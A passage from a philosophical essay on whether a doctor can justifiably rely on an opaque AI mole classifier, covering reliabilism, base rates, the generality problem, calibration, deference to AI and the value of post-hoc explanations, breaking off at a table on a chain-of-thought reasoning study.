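Scientific practice covers how well the algorithm draws on established concepts and expert knowledge. Wu and Zhang's face classifier did well on technical performance but badly here, because it reflected no theory of crime. Durán contrasts it with BenevolentAI, a system that searched medical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Its developers had built in known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. Durán argues that if a system without this knowledge had proposed the same drug, researchers would have needed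 clinical trials and a connection to what they already knew about the disease before they were justified in believing the result.

Social acceptance depends on whether the relevant communities have debated, replicated and accepted the results. After baricitinib was proposed, other researchers warned that the drug could leave some patients more vulnerable to other viruses, and the team that proposed it largely agreed. Durán also cites a model that gave asthma patients a low risk from pneumonia. The prediction was statistically accurate, but physicians regarded the model as unreliable because they had assumed that its predictions were for patients who all received the same care, and asthma patients had not.

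Durán holds that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, and he leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators. We therefore can't use his account to say whether the mole classifier, which has good test figures but no record of outside debate, is reliable enough. The purpose of the non-technical indicators is also unclear. If they are further evidence that the outputs will be true, more and better testing could in principle replace them. If they are requirements in their own right, a belief could come from an algorithm that is nearly always right and still be unjustified, which is hard to reconcile with Durán's definition of reliability. His verdict on the face classifier suggests the second reading, which would make premise 4 false as stated.

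Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine. They imagine "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a given dose because the system is reliable. They add that reliability can differ between institutions, and give the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments that was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

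They also quote a more formal version of the view, that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that produced its earlier results by luck. This only compares two probabilities, and it can be true when both are low. The doctor needs to know how likely it is that this mole is diseased, which depends on something that isn't a property of the classifier.

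### Base rates

Half of the lesions in the company's test set were diseased. Suppose that only 2% of the lesions the doctor photographs are diseased. The table shows the results for 2,000 lesions in each setting, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

| | Company's test set | Doctor's clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased lesions | 1,000 | 40 |
| Diseased lesions flagged | 900 | 36 |
| Healthy lesions | 1,000 | 1,960 |
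| Healthy lesions flagged | 50 | 98 |
| "Diseased" outputs that are right | 900/950 = 94.7% | 36/134 = 26.9% |
| "Healthy" outputs that are right | 950/1,050 = 90.5% | 1,862/1,866 = 99.8% |
| All outputs that are right | 92.5% | 94.9% |

When the classifier outputs "diseased", the lesion is therefore healthy almost three times out of four. The classifier is no worse than before at telling diseased lesions from healthy ones. But the doctor now sees 49 healthy lesions for every diseased one, so a 5% false alarm rate produces more than twice as many false alarms as there are diseased lesions.

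If π is the share of lesions that are diseased (the base rate), Bayes' theorem gives

P(diseased | flagged) = 0.90π / [0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)].

The classifier flags 90% of diseased lesions and 5% of healthy ones, so a flag is 18 times as likely for a diseased lesion as for a healthy one. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 18. The odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1 in the test set, but only from 1:49 to 18:49 in the clinic, which is a probability of about 27%. A flagged lesion is more likely to be diseased than healthy only if the base rate is above about 5.3%.

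The last row of the table shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to a single output. The classifier is right more often in the clinic than in the test, although most of its "diseased" outputs in the clinic are wrong. A broken device that always displayed "healthy" would have a higher overall accuracy there than the classifier, because it would be right in 98% of cases.

A reliabilist can accept all of this. She might say that the process that produced the doctor's belief was believing a mole to be diseased because the classifier flagged it. In this clinic that process leads to a true belief only 27% of the time, so the belief is unjustified. This verdict seems right, but it requires a change to premise 4. Justification now depends on whether outputs of this kind are usually right where the doctor uses the tool, rather than on whether the tool is reliable. We then need to know what counts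 as "this kind".

### The generality problem

Any output belongs to many classes, and the tool may have a different error rate in each. Suppose the doctor's patient has had skin cancer before, that 20% of the lesions she photographs on such patients are diseased, and that only 5% of the small ones are. As in an earlier example, suppose the classifier detects 70% of small diseased lesions. If its specificity is 95% throughout, the output "diseased" for a small mole on this patient belongs to all of these classes:

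| Class of outputs | Share that are right |
|---|---|
| All outputs in the clinic | 94.9% |
| "Diseased" outputs in the clinic | 26.9% |
| "Diseased" outputs for patients with earlier skin cancer | 81.8% |
| "Diseased" outputs for small lesions on those patients | 42.4% |

Whether the doctor's belief counts as justified depends on which row we choose. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It arises for every version of process reliabilism, because reliability is the success rate of a type of process, and each event in which someone forms a belief belongs to many types.

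James Beebe proposes a statistical solution. Roughly, we keep dividing a class until no further division changes the error rate. Dutant and Olsson prove that this approach either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same thing as truth. The second result could arise because, if we may divide the outputs by any feature, we can go on until we reach a class in which every output is right or every output is wrong. A belief would then be reliably formed only if it were true, and a justified belief could never be false.

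Buijsman argues in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2024) that describing the process in more detail would not solve the problem for AI systems, which are often reliable for a substantial range of inputs but not for all. The doctor, for example, takes a photograph, reads the screen and believes what it displays whether the mole is large or small, but the success of this process depends on the photograph. So even if philosophers agreed on how to describe the process, they would still have to say which inputs to use when measuring its reliability.

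In practice, the doctor could use the narrowest class for which she has enough cases to estimate an error rate. This is sensible, but it doesn't quite fit reliabilism. Goldman wanted a belief's justification to depend on how reliable the process really is, whereas the doctor's choice of class depends on what data somebody happened to collect. Two doctors with the same classifier and the same patient could use different classes and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

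The problem matters in practice when a tool is reliable overall but fails badly on a class of cases nobody thought of. Paul Humphreys has argued that a single egregious error can be enough to withdraw the judgement that an algorithm is reliable, even if such errors are too rare to affect its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses the case of Kathryn, a patient whom the NarxCare system wrongly flagged as misusing prescription drugs. Her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, and the system could not tell them from her own.

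Durán replies to Humphreys by separating random errors from systematic ones. If an algorithm repeats a serious error when rerun under similar conditions, the error is probably systematic. If not, the user may have had bad luck and can still regard the algorithm as reliable. This test doesn't help much with the mole classifier, because its weights are fixed. The same photograph gives the same output every time, so every error would count as systematic.

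For systematic errors, Durán suggests limiting the claim of reliability to certain conditions. If a face recognition system works well on uncovered faces, its users should suspend judgement about people in masks without giving up the system. This works once somebody knows that masks cause errors. In a case like Kathryn's, where no one had thought of pets, he relies on people to debate the system's merits and to check important outputs against other records. He accepts that checking every output would defeat the purpose of having the system. But a user who checks only the outputs that seem important will miss many errors in the others.

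### Mr Truetemp

Suppose we could settle which class matters, and that the tool is reliable in it. Keith Lehrer devised a case to show that this still isn't enough. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and causes him to have correct thoughts about it. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and he is right. He has no idea why he has such thoughts, and he has never checked them against a thermometer. Lehrer concluded that he does not know what the temperature is. Olsson, in *Reliabilism*, lists the case among the standard objections to reliabilism, along with clairvoyants such as BonJour's Norman.

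Mr Truetemp is more relevant to design dependence than Norman, because his implant has a designer. We can suppose that the surgeon tested it 10,000 times before the operation and never found an error. The tests would give the surgeon excellent evidence that the implant is reliable, but they would not make Mr Truetemp's beliefs any more justified, because he has never heard of them. The nurse's thermometer may be no more accurate than his implant, but she knows that she is reading a thermometer, and she has the expectations of its makers that Goldberg describes.

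A reliabilist could reply that Mr Truetemp has a defeater. He knows that people cannot normally sense the exact temperature, and if he thought about this he would stop trusting his hunches, so his belief fails Goldman's extra condition. This is a good reply about Mr Truetemp, but it doesn't apply to the doctor who finds an unlabelled app on a hospital tablet. She knows that apps can be accurate and has no particular reason to distrust this one. But she has no reason to trust it either, and her belief still seems unjustified.

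We could remedy this, much as Sosa does, by requiring a believer who relies on an instrument to have some reason to think the process reliable. Extending the requirement to all beliefs would be too strict, since small children presumably have justified beliefs about what they see without any views on the reliability of eyesight. The nurse and the doctor would both easily meet the requirement for instruments.

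### The driver and her fuel gauge

Not every apparent reason will do. Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge displays, although she has no evidence that it is reliable. In fact it is. She goes through these steps:

1. She looks at the gauge and believes that the tank is full.
2. She also notices that the gauge reads "full".
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion.
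4. She does this many times, with different readings, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

A reliabilist seems bound to accept her conclusion. The gauge is reliable, so her beliefs about the tank are justified. Her eyesight is also reliable, so her beliefs about what the gauge reads are justified too. Steps 3 and 4 use ordinary logic and generalisation from many cases. But she has never looked in the tank, and nearly everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about whether the gauge works. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, or the problem of easy knowledge.

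To support the claim that a gauge works, evidence must be more likely to turn up when the gauge works than when it doesn't. Roxanne compares the gauge with a belief she took from the gauge, so the two are certain to agree either way, and their agreement is no evidence that the gauge works. Even a gauge that gave random readings would pass her test. To find out whether hers works, she needs a separate measure of the fuel that could differ from the gauge's reading, such as the amount shown on the pump when she fills the tank.

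Reliabilists disagree about how to block the inference. Some would require Roxanne to have a reason to trust the gauge before she can be justified in believing its readings, as Mr Truetemp's case suggested. Others would accept that her beliefs about the tank are justified but reject any inference to the gauge's reliability that could not have shown it to be unreliable. Under both approaches, a tool's own outputs cannot be the standard for testing it.

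The mole company avoided this mistake by using pathologists' diagnoses as its standard. But a test can be partly circular. Suppose the pathologists had seen the classifier's output first and, in one out of five cases where it was wrong, had changed their diagnosis to match. Then 20 of its 100 misses would count as correctly classified healthy lesions, and 10 of its 50 false alarms would count as correctly detected diseased lesions. The measured sensitivity would rise from 90% to 910/990, or 91.9%, and the specificity from 95% to 970/1,010, or 96.0%. The classifier would look better because its errors had influenced the diagnoses used to judge it. The sepsis alerts may have had a similar effect on the records used to judge them.

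### Calibrated scores and abstention

Many classifiers produce a score as well as a label, which can help with both base rates and the generality problem. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of cases with that score that turn out positive, so 93% of moles that score 0.93 should be diseased. With a calibrated score, the doctor could have a degree of confidence suited to this mole instead of relying on a single figure for every flagged lesion.

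Calibration depends on the base rate too. If the company calibrated its scores on a test set in which half the lesions were diseased, the doctor has to convert them. She turns the score into odds and multiplies these by the odds of disease in her clinic, 1/49. (The odds in the test set were 1:1, so they make no difference here.)

| Score, calibrated on the test set | Probability of disease in the clinic |
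|---|---|
| 0.93 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

A user who took a score of 0.93 at face value would be badly mistaken. The conversion is correct only if the proportion of diseased lesions is the only difference between the test and the clinic.

Even perfect calibration isn't enough. If a device gave every mole in the clinic the same score of 0.02, and that was the overall rate, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling moles apart. A score of 0.93 is also an average over all the moles that receive it. The true rate could be 99% for pale skin and 70% for dark skin, so the doctor would also want results for each group of patients, but small groups again mean wide margins of error.

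Another option is to let the tool abstain. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, add a check to an ordinary neural network to judge whether each individual prediction can be relied on. For each new input, the program looks for training examples that lie within a fixed distance of it, both in the input itself and in the network's internal layers. It then compares the labels of these neighbours with the network's prediction:

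- If all the neighbours have the predicted label, the output is "I know".
- If some have the predicted label and others do not, it is "I may know".
- If the program finds no neighbours in one of the layers, or none with the predicted label, it is "I don't know".

If the distance is tiny, the program finds no neighbours and never outputs "I know". A huge distance gives every input neighbours of every kind, so the program always outputs "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose a distance that makes "I know" as common as possible on a separate set of examples.

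The classifier could help the doctor considerably by abstaining on doubtful cases. Suppose it then flags only 70% of diseased lesions but also only 1% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, she would see about 14 correct flags and 10 false ones, so a flag would be right 59% of the time instead of 27%. But she would have to examine the doubtful cases herself.

But the check can fail in the same way as the network. If surgeons have drawn on most of the diseased moles in the training photographs, a healthy mole with ink around it may have only diseased neighbours, and the program would output "I know". The program measures similarity partly by features that the network has learned, and these may include the ink.

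### Justified belief and justified action

The doctor can have good reason to remove a mole that she doesn't believe is diseased. Suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as removing a healthy mole. Removing a mole is then the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above 1/101, or about 1%. At the clinic, a flagged mole has a 27% chance of being diseased, so she should remove it. A mole that the tool classifies as healthy has about a 0.2% chance, so on this evidence alone she should leave it. The tool is therefore very useful for choosing which moles to biopsy, even though most of its flags are false.

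Durán and Jongsma argue that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for a justified action. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups could be fully justified in believing the algorithm's result and still disagree about what to do, because they weigh the harms differently.

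The biopsy may look like a counterexample to the claim that justified belief is necessary, because the doctor acts without being justified in believing that the mole is diseased. Defenders of the claim could answer that she still needs a justified belief about the risk. That seems right, but it changes what design dependence has to support. Often the designers' tests need only justify a belief such as "this mole is much more likely than most to be diseased", and they can do this even when they can't justify a belief in the output itself.

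Schmidt and Blatt think that to act responsibly on an output, an agent also needs reasons to believe that the process behind it is reliable, because she can't step outside her own point of view to see whether it is. They call this internal justification. One of their examples is a police officer who uses a robot to map radiation in a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so it may miss contamination from anything else. The officer can use the map responsibly if she knows this, but if she doesn't, she may conclude from a clear map that a room is safe.

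This requirement explains why the two doctors with the same leaflet seem equally blameless, although one has a corrupted copy of the classifier. Both have good reasons to rely on their copies. Mr Truetemp has no such reasons, so he would be irresponsible to set an incubator's temperature by his hunches, even though they would be correct. A defender of premise 4 can therefore keep an externalist account of justified belief and add the internal requirement for action.

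Schmidt and Blatt's claim that a tool must be more accurate when the moral stakes are higher is an example of pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes can affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. In the usual example, a driver who wants to make a deposit sees a long queue at her bank on a Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, because she remembers that it is open then. Most people would say that she knows the bank will be open if little depends on it, but many would say that she doesn't know until she has checked the opening hours if missing the deposit would be disastrous. Schmidt and Blatt add that users also need better reasons for trusting a tool when more is at stake. Philosophers who reject pragmatic encroachment can say that the stakes affect only how sure someone should be before acting, as in the biopsy calculation.

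### Weighing an output against other reasons

The doctor usually has other evidence about the mole, such as what she can see and what the patient tells her. Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, have argued that when a person recognises someone as an authority, she should let the authority's judgement replace her own reasons instead of adding to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls the corresponding view of machines AI preemptionism. The argument for it is that if the tool has a better track record than the doctor, she will be right most often if she always agrees with it.

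Lange objects that this is riskier with AI systems than with human experts. Users may assume that such a successful system has already taken their reasons into account. The system also shows no hesitation or self-doubt to warn them of a mistake. And if its output comes without reasons, a doctor who abandons her own reasons has no others to replace them.

Lange proposes instead that an output should count as one reason among others. The user should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but should withhold or reconsider her deference when the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when she has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. He argues that this would also help experts keep their skills, since they would have to go on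 using them. He thinks that few current systems meet the conditions for such deference.

The mole example supports his view. Suppose the doctor's own examination correctly identifies 80% of diseased lesions and 80% of healthy ones, so it is clearly less accurate than the classifier. A suspicious appearance multiplies the odds of disease by 0.80/0.20 = 4, and a harmless one by 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. If her errors are unrelated to the classifier's, she can combine the two:

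| Classifier | Doctor's examination | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diseased" | Not used | 18:49 | 27% |
| "Diseased" | Suspicious | 72:49 | 60% |
| "Diseased" | Harmless | 4.5:49 | 8% |

She would lose this information if she let the output replace her own judgement. The track-record argument shows only that she should not prefer her own opinion whenever the two disagree, not that she should ignore it. Adding a weaker source of evidence to a stronger one can improve her judgement if she gives it the right weight. The base rate is also one of her own reasons, and without it she might take "diseased" at face value.

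Getting the weights right is harder than the table suggests. If the classifier has learned to respond to the same ragged borders that worry the doctor, adding her suspicion partly counts the same evidence twice, and 60% is too high. If it responds to something she can't see, her suspicion and its output are closer to independent. Lange's condition about evidence that the system did not consider raises the same difficulty, because the doctor has to judge what evidence the classifier has already used and nobody can tell her.

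## What is lost when nobody can explain an output

The company can't tell the doctor which features of the mole its classifier responded to. Before asking whether this weakens her justification, we need to separate what the company knows about its product from what it doesn't.

### Kinds of opacity

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) adds to his definition of opacity that people can differ over which elements of a process bear on whether to believe its result. One mathematician may count a step in a proof as part of a theorem's justification, while another finds it too trivial to include.

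The same disagreement could arise over the classifier. A reliabilist might say that once tests have shown the classifier to be reliable, its inner workings are irrelevant to whether to believe an output. If that's right, the classifier isn't opaque in Humphreys's sense, so his definition can't settle whether the doctor needs an explanation.

Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, whose calculations are so fast and so complex that nobody can examine them all. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed isn't the difficulty. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can go through it afterwards. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that people may have of a program:

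- Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the general rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data it used.

People can have one kind of transparency without the others. Programmers of large climate models often add small fixes, known as kludges, that make the program work but have no basis in climate theory. After enough of these, nobody may be sure what algorithm the whole program follows, even though people wrote every line. The doctor with the corrupted copy of the classifier lacks run transparency, because she doesn't know that the software on her device differs from the software the company tested.

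| | Thermometer | Climate model | Mole classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | Known | Partly known, because of kludges | Known for the training, unknown for the trained network |
| How the code carries them out | Known | Hard to follow | Known for the arithmetic, unknown for any rule about moles |
| What happened in one run | Easy to record and check | Possible to record, but too long to check by hand | Possible to record, but too long to check by hand |

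Creel points out that a machine learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. The mole company can state only the first.

Creel thinks scientists should try to make their systems more transparent, partly because this helps them find artifacts, which are results the designers did not expect or want. Scientists often have no other way to check a result. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, have considered using neural networks to decide which particle collisions to keep. The collider produces about 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting procedure discards all but 100. If it discards an interesting one, nobody can examine it later. The doctor is in a similar position with the moles that the classifier labels healthy, since she seldom removes one.

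### Duede's argument

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers. He asks what could justify this reliance, and considers the reasons people have for relying on other things.

Duede begins with track records. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody knows how many failed networks researchers have thrown away. A particular network's test score isn't enough either, since networks with equal scores can behave differently in use. He adds that many real-world quantities have fat-tailed distributions, in which very unusual cases are collectively fairly common. A test set can contain many of these cases and still miss many others.

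This last point is weaker for a classifier whose outputs are either right or wrong. If the test cases and the doctor's cases come from the same population, the test already includes unusual lesions in roughly the right proportion. The classifier's mistakes on them count towards its measured error rate, and the margin of error is no wider than usual. Fat tails matter more when some errors are much bigger than others. For example, a network that predicts flood heights might be within a few centimetres for years and then be wrong by several metres. Fat tails also matter if unusual cases are more common in use than in the test. For the mole classifier, Duede's objection to track records is therefore mainly a doubt about premise 3, that the present use resembles the tests.

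Duede then turns to instruments that depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, the process has four steps:

1. Radiation enters a tube of inert gas with an electric field across it.
2. The radiation knocks an electron loose from the gas.
3. The field drives this electron on to free more electrons, which free still more.
4. The avalanche of electrons produces a charge that the device can detect.

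As long as the voltage is high enough, the radiation necessarily produces the charge. Scientists can rely on the counter because they have good reason to believe that a continuous causal process connects it to what it measures. A neural network also runs on a physical computer, but Duede argues that its reliability doesn't come from the hardware. The learned function determines the output, so a person with enough time could get the same output by doing the calculations on paper.

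That makes the network seem more like a computer simulation, which depends on theory. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its equations have no exact solution, so a program approximates the motion in many tiny steps. Nobody checks every step, but physicists know the equations, and mathematicians know why the approximation works and under what conditions. So although Humphreys classes simulations as opaque, Duede thinks their users can be justified in trusting them. A program that guessed the pendulum's position at random might occasionally be right, but nobody could know when. With a neural network, scientists know how the arithmetic proceeds, but not what principles it implements or where those principles stop working.

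Finally, Duede considers trust in experts. If a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true, the physicist can believe it without following the proof. She may know that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. These are good reasons only because somebody has examined the proof. Duede quotes John Hardwig's remark that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone "who possesses the necessary evidence". Even if we say that a neural network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them, so the chain never reaches such a person.

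Duede concludes that if scientists are justified in relying on deep learning, the justification must be of a new kind. He expects it to come from experiments on the networks, in which researchers study a network as they would any other part of the world. Koskinen has a similar worry, but hers is about who can take responsibility for an opaque tool rather than the evidence that it works.

### The early telescope

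One of Duede's examples is the telescope, which people trusted before anyone could explain how it worked. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, and the optics of the time could not account for refraction, the bending of light as it passes into and out of glass. Galileo kept improving his telescopes anyway. Alchemists likewise used litmus to test for acidity centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. Duede thinks that these users could be justified in trusting an instrument once careful tests had shown them when it worked, and that they could leave explaining how it worked to physics.

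The telescope shows that a belief based on an instrument can be justified even if nobody can explain the reading. Duede doesn't claim otherwise. He needs only the claim that the astronomers had a stable physical process linking Jupiter to the image in the eyepiece, and that users of neural networks lack such a process. But a physical process also links the mole to the classifier's output. Light from the mole reaches the camera's sensor, the camera turns the sensor's signals into numbers, and a chip multiplies and adds them. The network is even more stable than a lens in one respect, because its weights don't get scratched or dusty.

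It is also unclear how the astronomers could have known that the process was stable, since they had no theory of it. An astronomer could check what his telescope showed of a distant church tower by walking over to it, but he couldn't do the same for Jupiter. To believe what he saw there, he had to assume that the telescope affected light from the planet as it affected light from the tower, and his only evidence for this was how lenses had behaved in the past. Duede says that such a track record is not enough for a neural network.

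The track record of lenses does apply to new cases more reliably than that of neural networks. People had used lenses for hundreds of years, and lenses of the same shape behaved alike whatever people looked at. A lens also tends to distort everything in a regular way, such as by blurring the edges or adding coloured fringes, so someone who has seen the distortion on a tower can recognise it on a planet. Neural networks are much less regular. Copies of a network with nearly the same test score can perform very differently on pixelated photographs, and a small printed patch can make a classifier label something else as a toaster.

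The telescope therefore supports Duede's conclusion that a good score justifies less trust in a network than a similar record justifies in a lens, but it casts doubt on his reason. The important difference seems to be how regularly each tool behaves, rather than whether a physical process or a learned function determines the output. Researchers can test regularity by experiment. If they found that some kind of network behaved as regularly as a lens over a certain range of photographs, the doctor could rely on it in that range much as astronomers relied on their telescopes. AlphaFold2's success on proteins whose shapes nobody had published suggests that this is achievable.

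### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine offers more examples of treatments that worked when nobody could explain them. The philosopher Alex John London has used such examples to argue that medical AI systems should be accurate first and explainable second. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out his case before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. Eric Topol adds electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective against severe depression although nobody knows how it works.

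London also thinks that explanations in medicine are often less well established than the results they are meant to explain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, removing as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. A doctor who had asked for an explanation of the operation would have received a plausible but misleading one.

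London concludes that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models is "a lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that patients will gain something to make up for the lost accuracy. He thinks regulators should still limit even an accurate system to the tasks for which researchers have validated it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

Hatherley and colleagues grant that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against giving up opaque systems altogether. But they deny that accuracy should always come first, because an accurate tool may not make patients healthier. A doctor has to act on the output, and she may ignore or misread it. Psychologists have found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it do well, a tendency they call algorithm aversion. People are more likely to show it if they are experts, have seen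 the algorithm make a mistake, or find the algorithm opaque.

Doctors might remove more diseased lesions with a less sensitive tool if they understood its flags. Suppose the mole classifier detects 90% of diseased lesions, but doctors remove only 70% of the lesions it correctly flags because they don't understand the flags. They then remove 63% of all diseased lesions. If a simpler tool detected only 80% but doctors acted on 90% of its correct flags, they would remove 72%. These figures are invented, and studies would have to test whether real doctors behave this way. The answer could differ from one tool to another.

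Hatherley and colleagues also question whether designers have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Cynthia Rudin's case for simple models is strongest for structured data, but Hatherley and colleagues note that she and Joanna Radin cite image-recognition studies in which researchers made deep networks easier to interpret without losing much accuracy. The mole company may therefore have had more choice than it seemed.

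This reply is mostly about what doctors do with outputs, so it doesn't show that the doctor's belief is unjustified. If she ignores a reliable tool only because she can't explain it, she may be making a mistake. But the reply exposes a gap in the analogy, because a trial of aspirin measures whether patients are in less pain, which is what they want from it, while the company's test measures only whether the classifier's labels match the pathologists' diagnoses. London could accept this criticism, since he wants trials that compare AI systems with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients, and the mole company hasn't run such a trial.

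### Drug trials and software tests

The analogy also assumes that generalisations from a software test are as stable as those from a drug trial. In both cases, researchers study some people and draw conclusions about others.

The results of a drug trial can apply in other hospitals even when nobody knows how the drug works. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies respond to it in broadly similar ways, so whatever the mechanism is, it is probably at work in most patients. The classifier's output can depend on things that vary much more between hospitals, such as cameras, lamps and whether surgeons mark the skin with a pen.

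A drug also stays the same after its trials. If a manufacturer changed the molecule, regulators would treat it as a new drug and ask for new trials. But software may change after its tests, as when hospitals retrained the second version of the Epic sepsis model.

The effects of drugs aren't perfectly stable, however. Patients in the clinic are often older or sicker than those in trials, and doctors have to guess how much this matters. Penicillin became less effective as bacteria evolved resistance. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare but often fatal illness. So a treatment can have an excellent record and still be dangerous for a group that nobody has thought to examine separately.

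Software is easier to retest than a drug. The company can run its network on thousands of photographs in an afternoon, whereas a drug trial may take years. It can also run the same photograph with and without ink, changing nothing else, which comes close to an ideal experiment. A drug trial can't do this, because no one can observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without the drug.

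Doctors trusted aspirin after long experience with very large numbers of patients, so London's analogy works best for a system that researchers have tested in many hospitals and left unchanged since. It gives little support for trusting the mole classifier, which has passed one test on one set of photographs.

### What an explanation could add to test results

Even if validated accuracy is enough in principle, an explanation might provide evidence that the tests lack. It could do this in three ways.

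An explanation could expose a shortcut that nobody had suspected, as when DeGrave and colleagues noticed that their networks responded to the letters on X-rays. Somebody would still have to judge whether the feature is relevant to the disease. That is easy for a letter on an X-ray but hard for a faint texture in the skin, which might be a real sign of cancer that dermatologists have missed.

An explanation could also show the limits of safe use. The thermometer's engineer may work out from the circuit that a weak battery will make the readings too high, and then design the device to switch off before this happens. He can draw conclusions about conditions he has never tested. Such knowledge would also justify an assessor in assigning a higher prior probability that the tool is fault-free.

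Lastly, an explanation could reveal that a particular case is an exception. The NarxCare system wrongly flagged Kathryn as misusing prescription drugs. If the output had listed the prescriptions behind it, she would have recognised her pets' medicines and could have corrected the mistake at once. A test result can't show that a particular case is an exception, because it gives only the error rate for a group of cases.

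We can estimate how much this might help the doctor with the 134 lesions that the classifier flags in her clinic. Suppose each flag came with an explanation, and she recognised an irrelevant cue, such as a hair or a scratch, behind 40 of the false alarms and 2 of the correct flags:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 36 | 98 | 27% |
| Flags with an irrelevant cue | 2 | 40 | 5% |
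| Other flags | 34 | 58 | 37% |

The explanations would help her only because they exposed irrelevant cues more often for false alarms than for correct flags. If they had exposed such cues equally often for both, all three rows would be 27%.

If she examines every explanation in this way, she is monitoring the classifier more closely. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, understand trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. They argue, within a reliabilist framework, that explanations do not add to a user's justified trust in an AI system. But they think explanations may add to the public's trust in the system and its user together. A patient who knows that the doctor can catch some of the classifier's mistakes has more reason to trust the doctor and the classifier together. They write that people who trust AI in this way must trust its users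 "not to trust AI completely".

All three benefits are ways of finding out how reliable the tool is, in general or in a particular case. They support the objection from opacity if it claims that explanations are useful evidence, but not if it claims that nobody can have a justified belief without one. If explanations matter as evidence, they are valuable only to the extent that they are accurate.

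### How well current methods explain

Most methods for explaining neural networks are post hoc, meaning that people apply them after training. One popular method produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Another finds a training example that resembles the case being explained.

Hatherley and colleagues object that such explanations only approximate what the network does, so users must also worry about whether the explanation is accurate. They also distinguish explaining an output from justifying it. If a map highlights the border of the mole, the doctor learns that the border mattered to the classifier, but not why this border makes cancer likely, which she needs to know if she disagrees.

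Duede makes the related point that a saliency map is local, which means it describes how the output for one photograph would change if the photograph changed slightly. It doesn't give the general rule, so it can't establish where the rule stops working. It is also unlike an expert's explanation. When a colleague explains a diagnosis, the doctor doesn't have to infer the reasons from how the colleague would have answered slightly different questions.

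There is also evidence that some of these explanation methods fail. In a study that Duede cites, Adebayo and colleagues erased what networks had learned by replacing their trained weights with random ones. Some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps cannot have depended much on what the network had learned. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports a mathematical result that several widely used methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves. Researchers also seldom have a correct explanation to compare with the one a method produces, whereas a thermometer maker can check a new thermometer against a laboratory reference.

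Oh nevertheless defends these methods. Scientists often use simplified models that they know to be partly false, and an approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis that they then test. This seems right, and it fits the case of the X-ray letters, where the researchers followed up the maps by swapping letters between images. But Oh is writing about scientific research, where people have time to run such tests, while the doctor has to decide about a mole today.

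*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Both benefits depend on whether readers can tell when an explanation is faulty.

### Whether readers catch the errors

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies this with models that answer questions about images and text. These models can write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. This seems to be the ordinary-language explanation that the mole classifier lacks.

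The researchers took 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture, and had a model write reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. After checking that the reasoning was sound, they altered it for some scenarios by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction or adding a detail that was not in the picture or text. Each of 800 online participants read one piece of reasoning with its verdict and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

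| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
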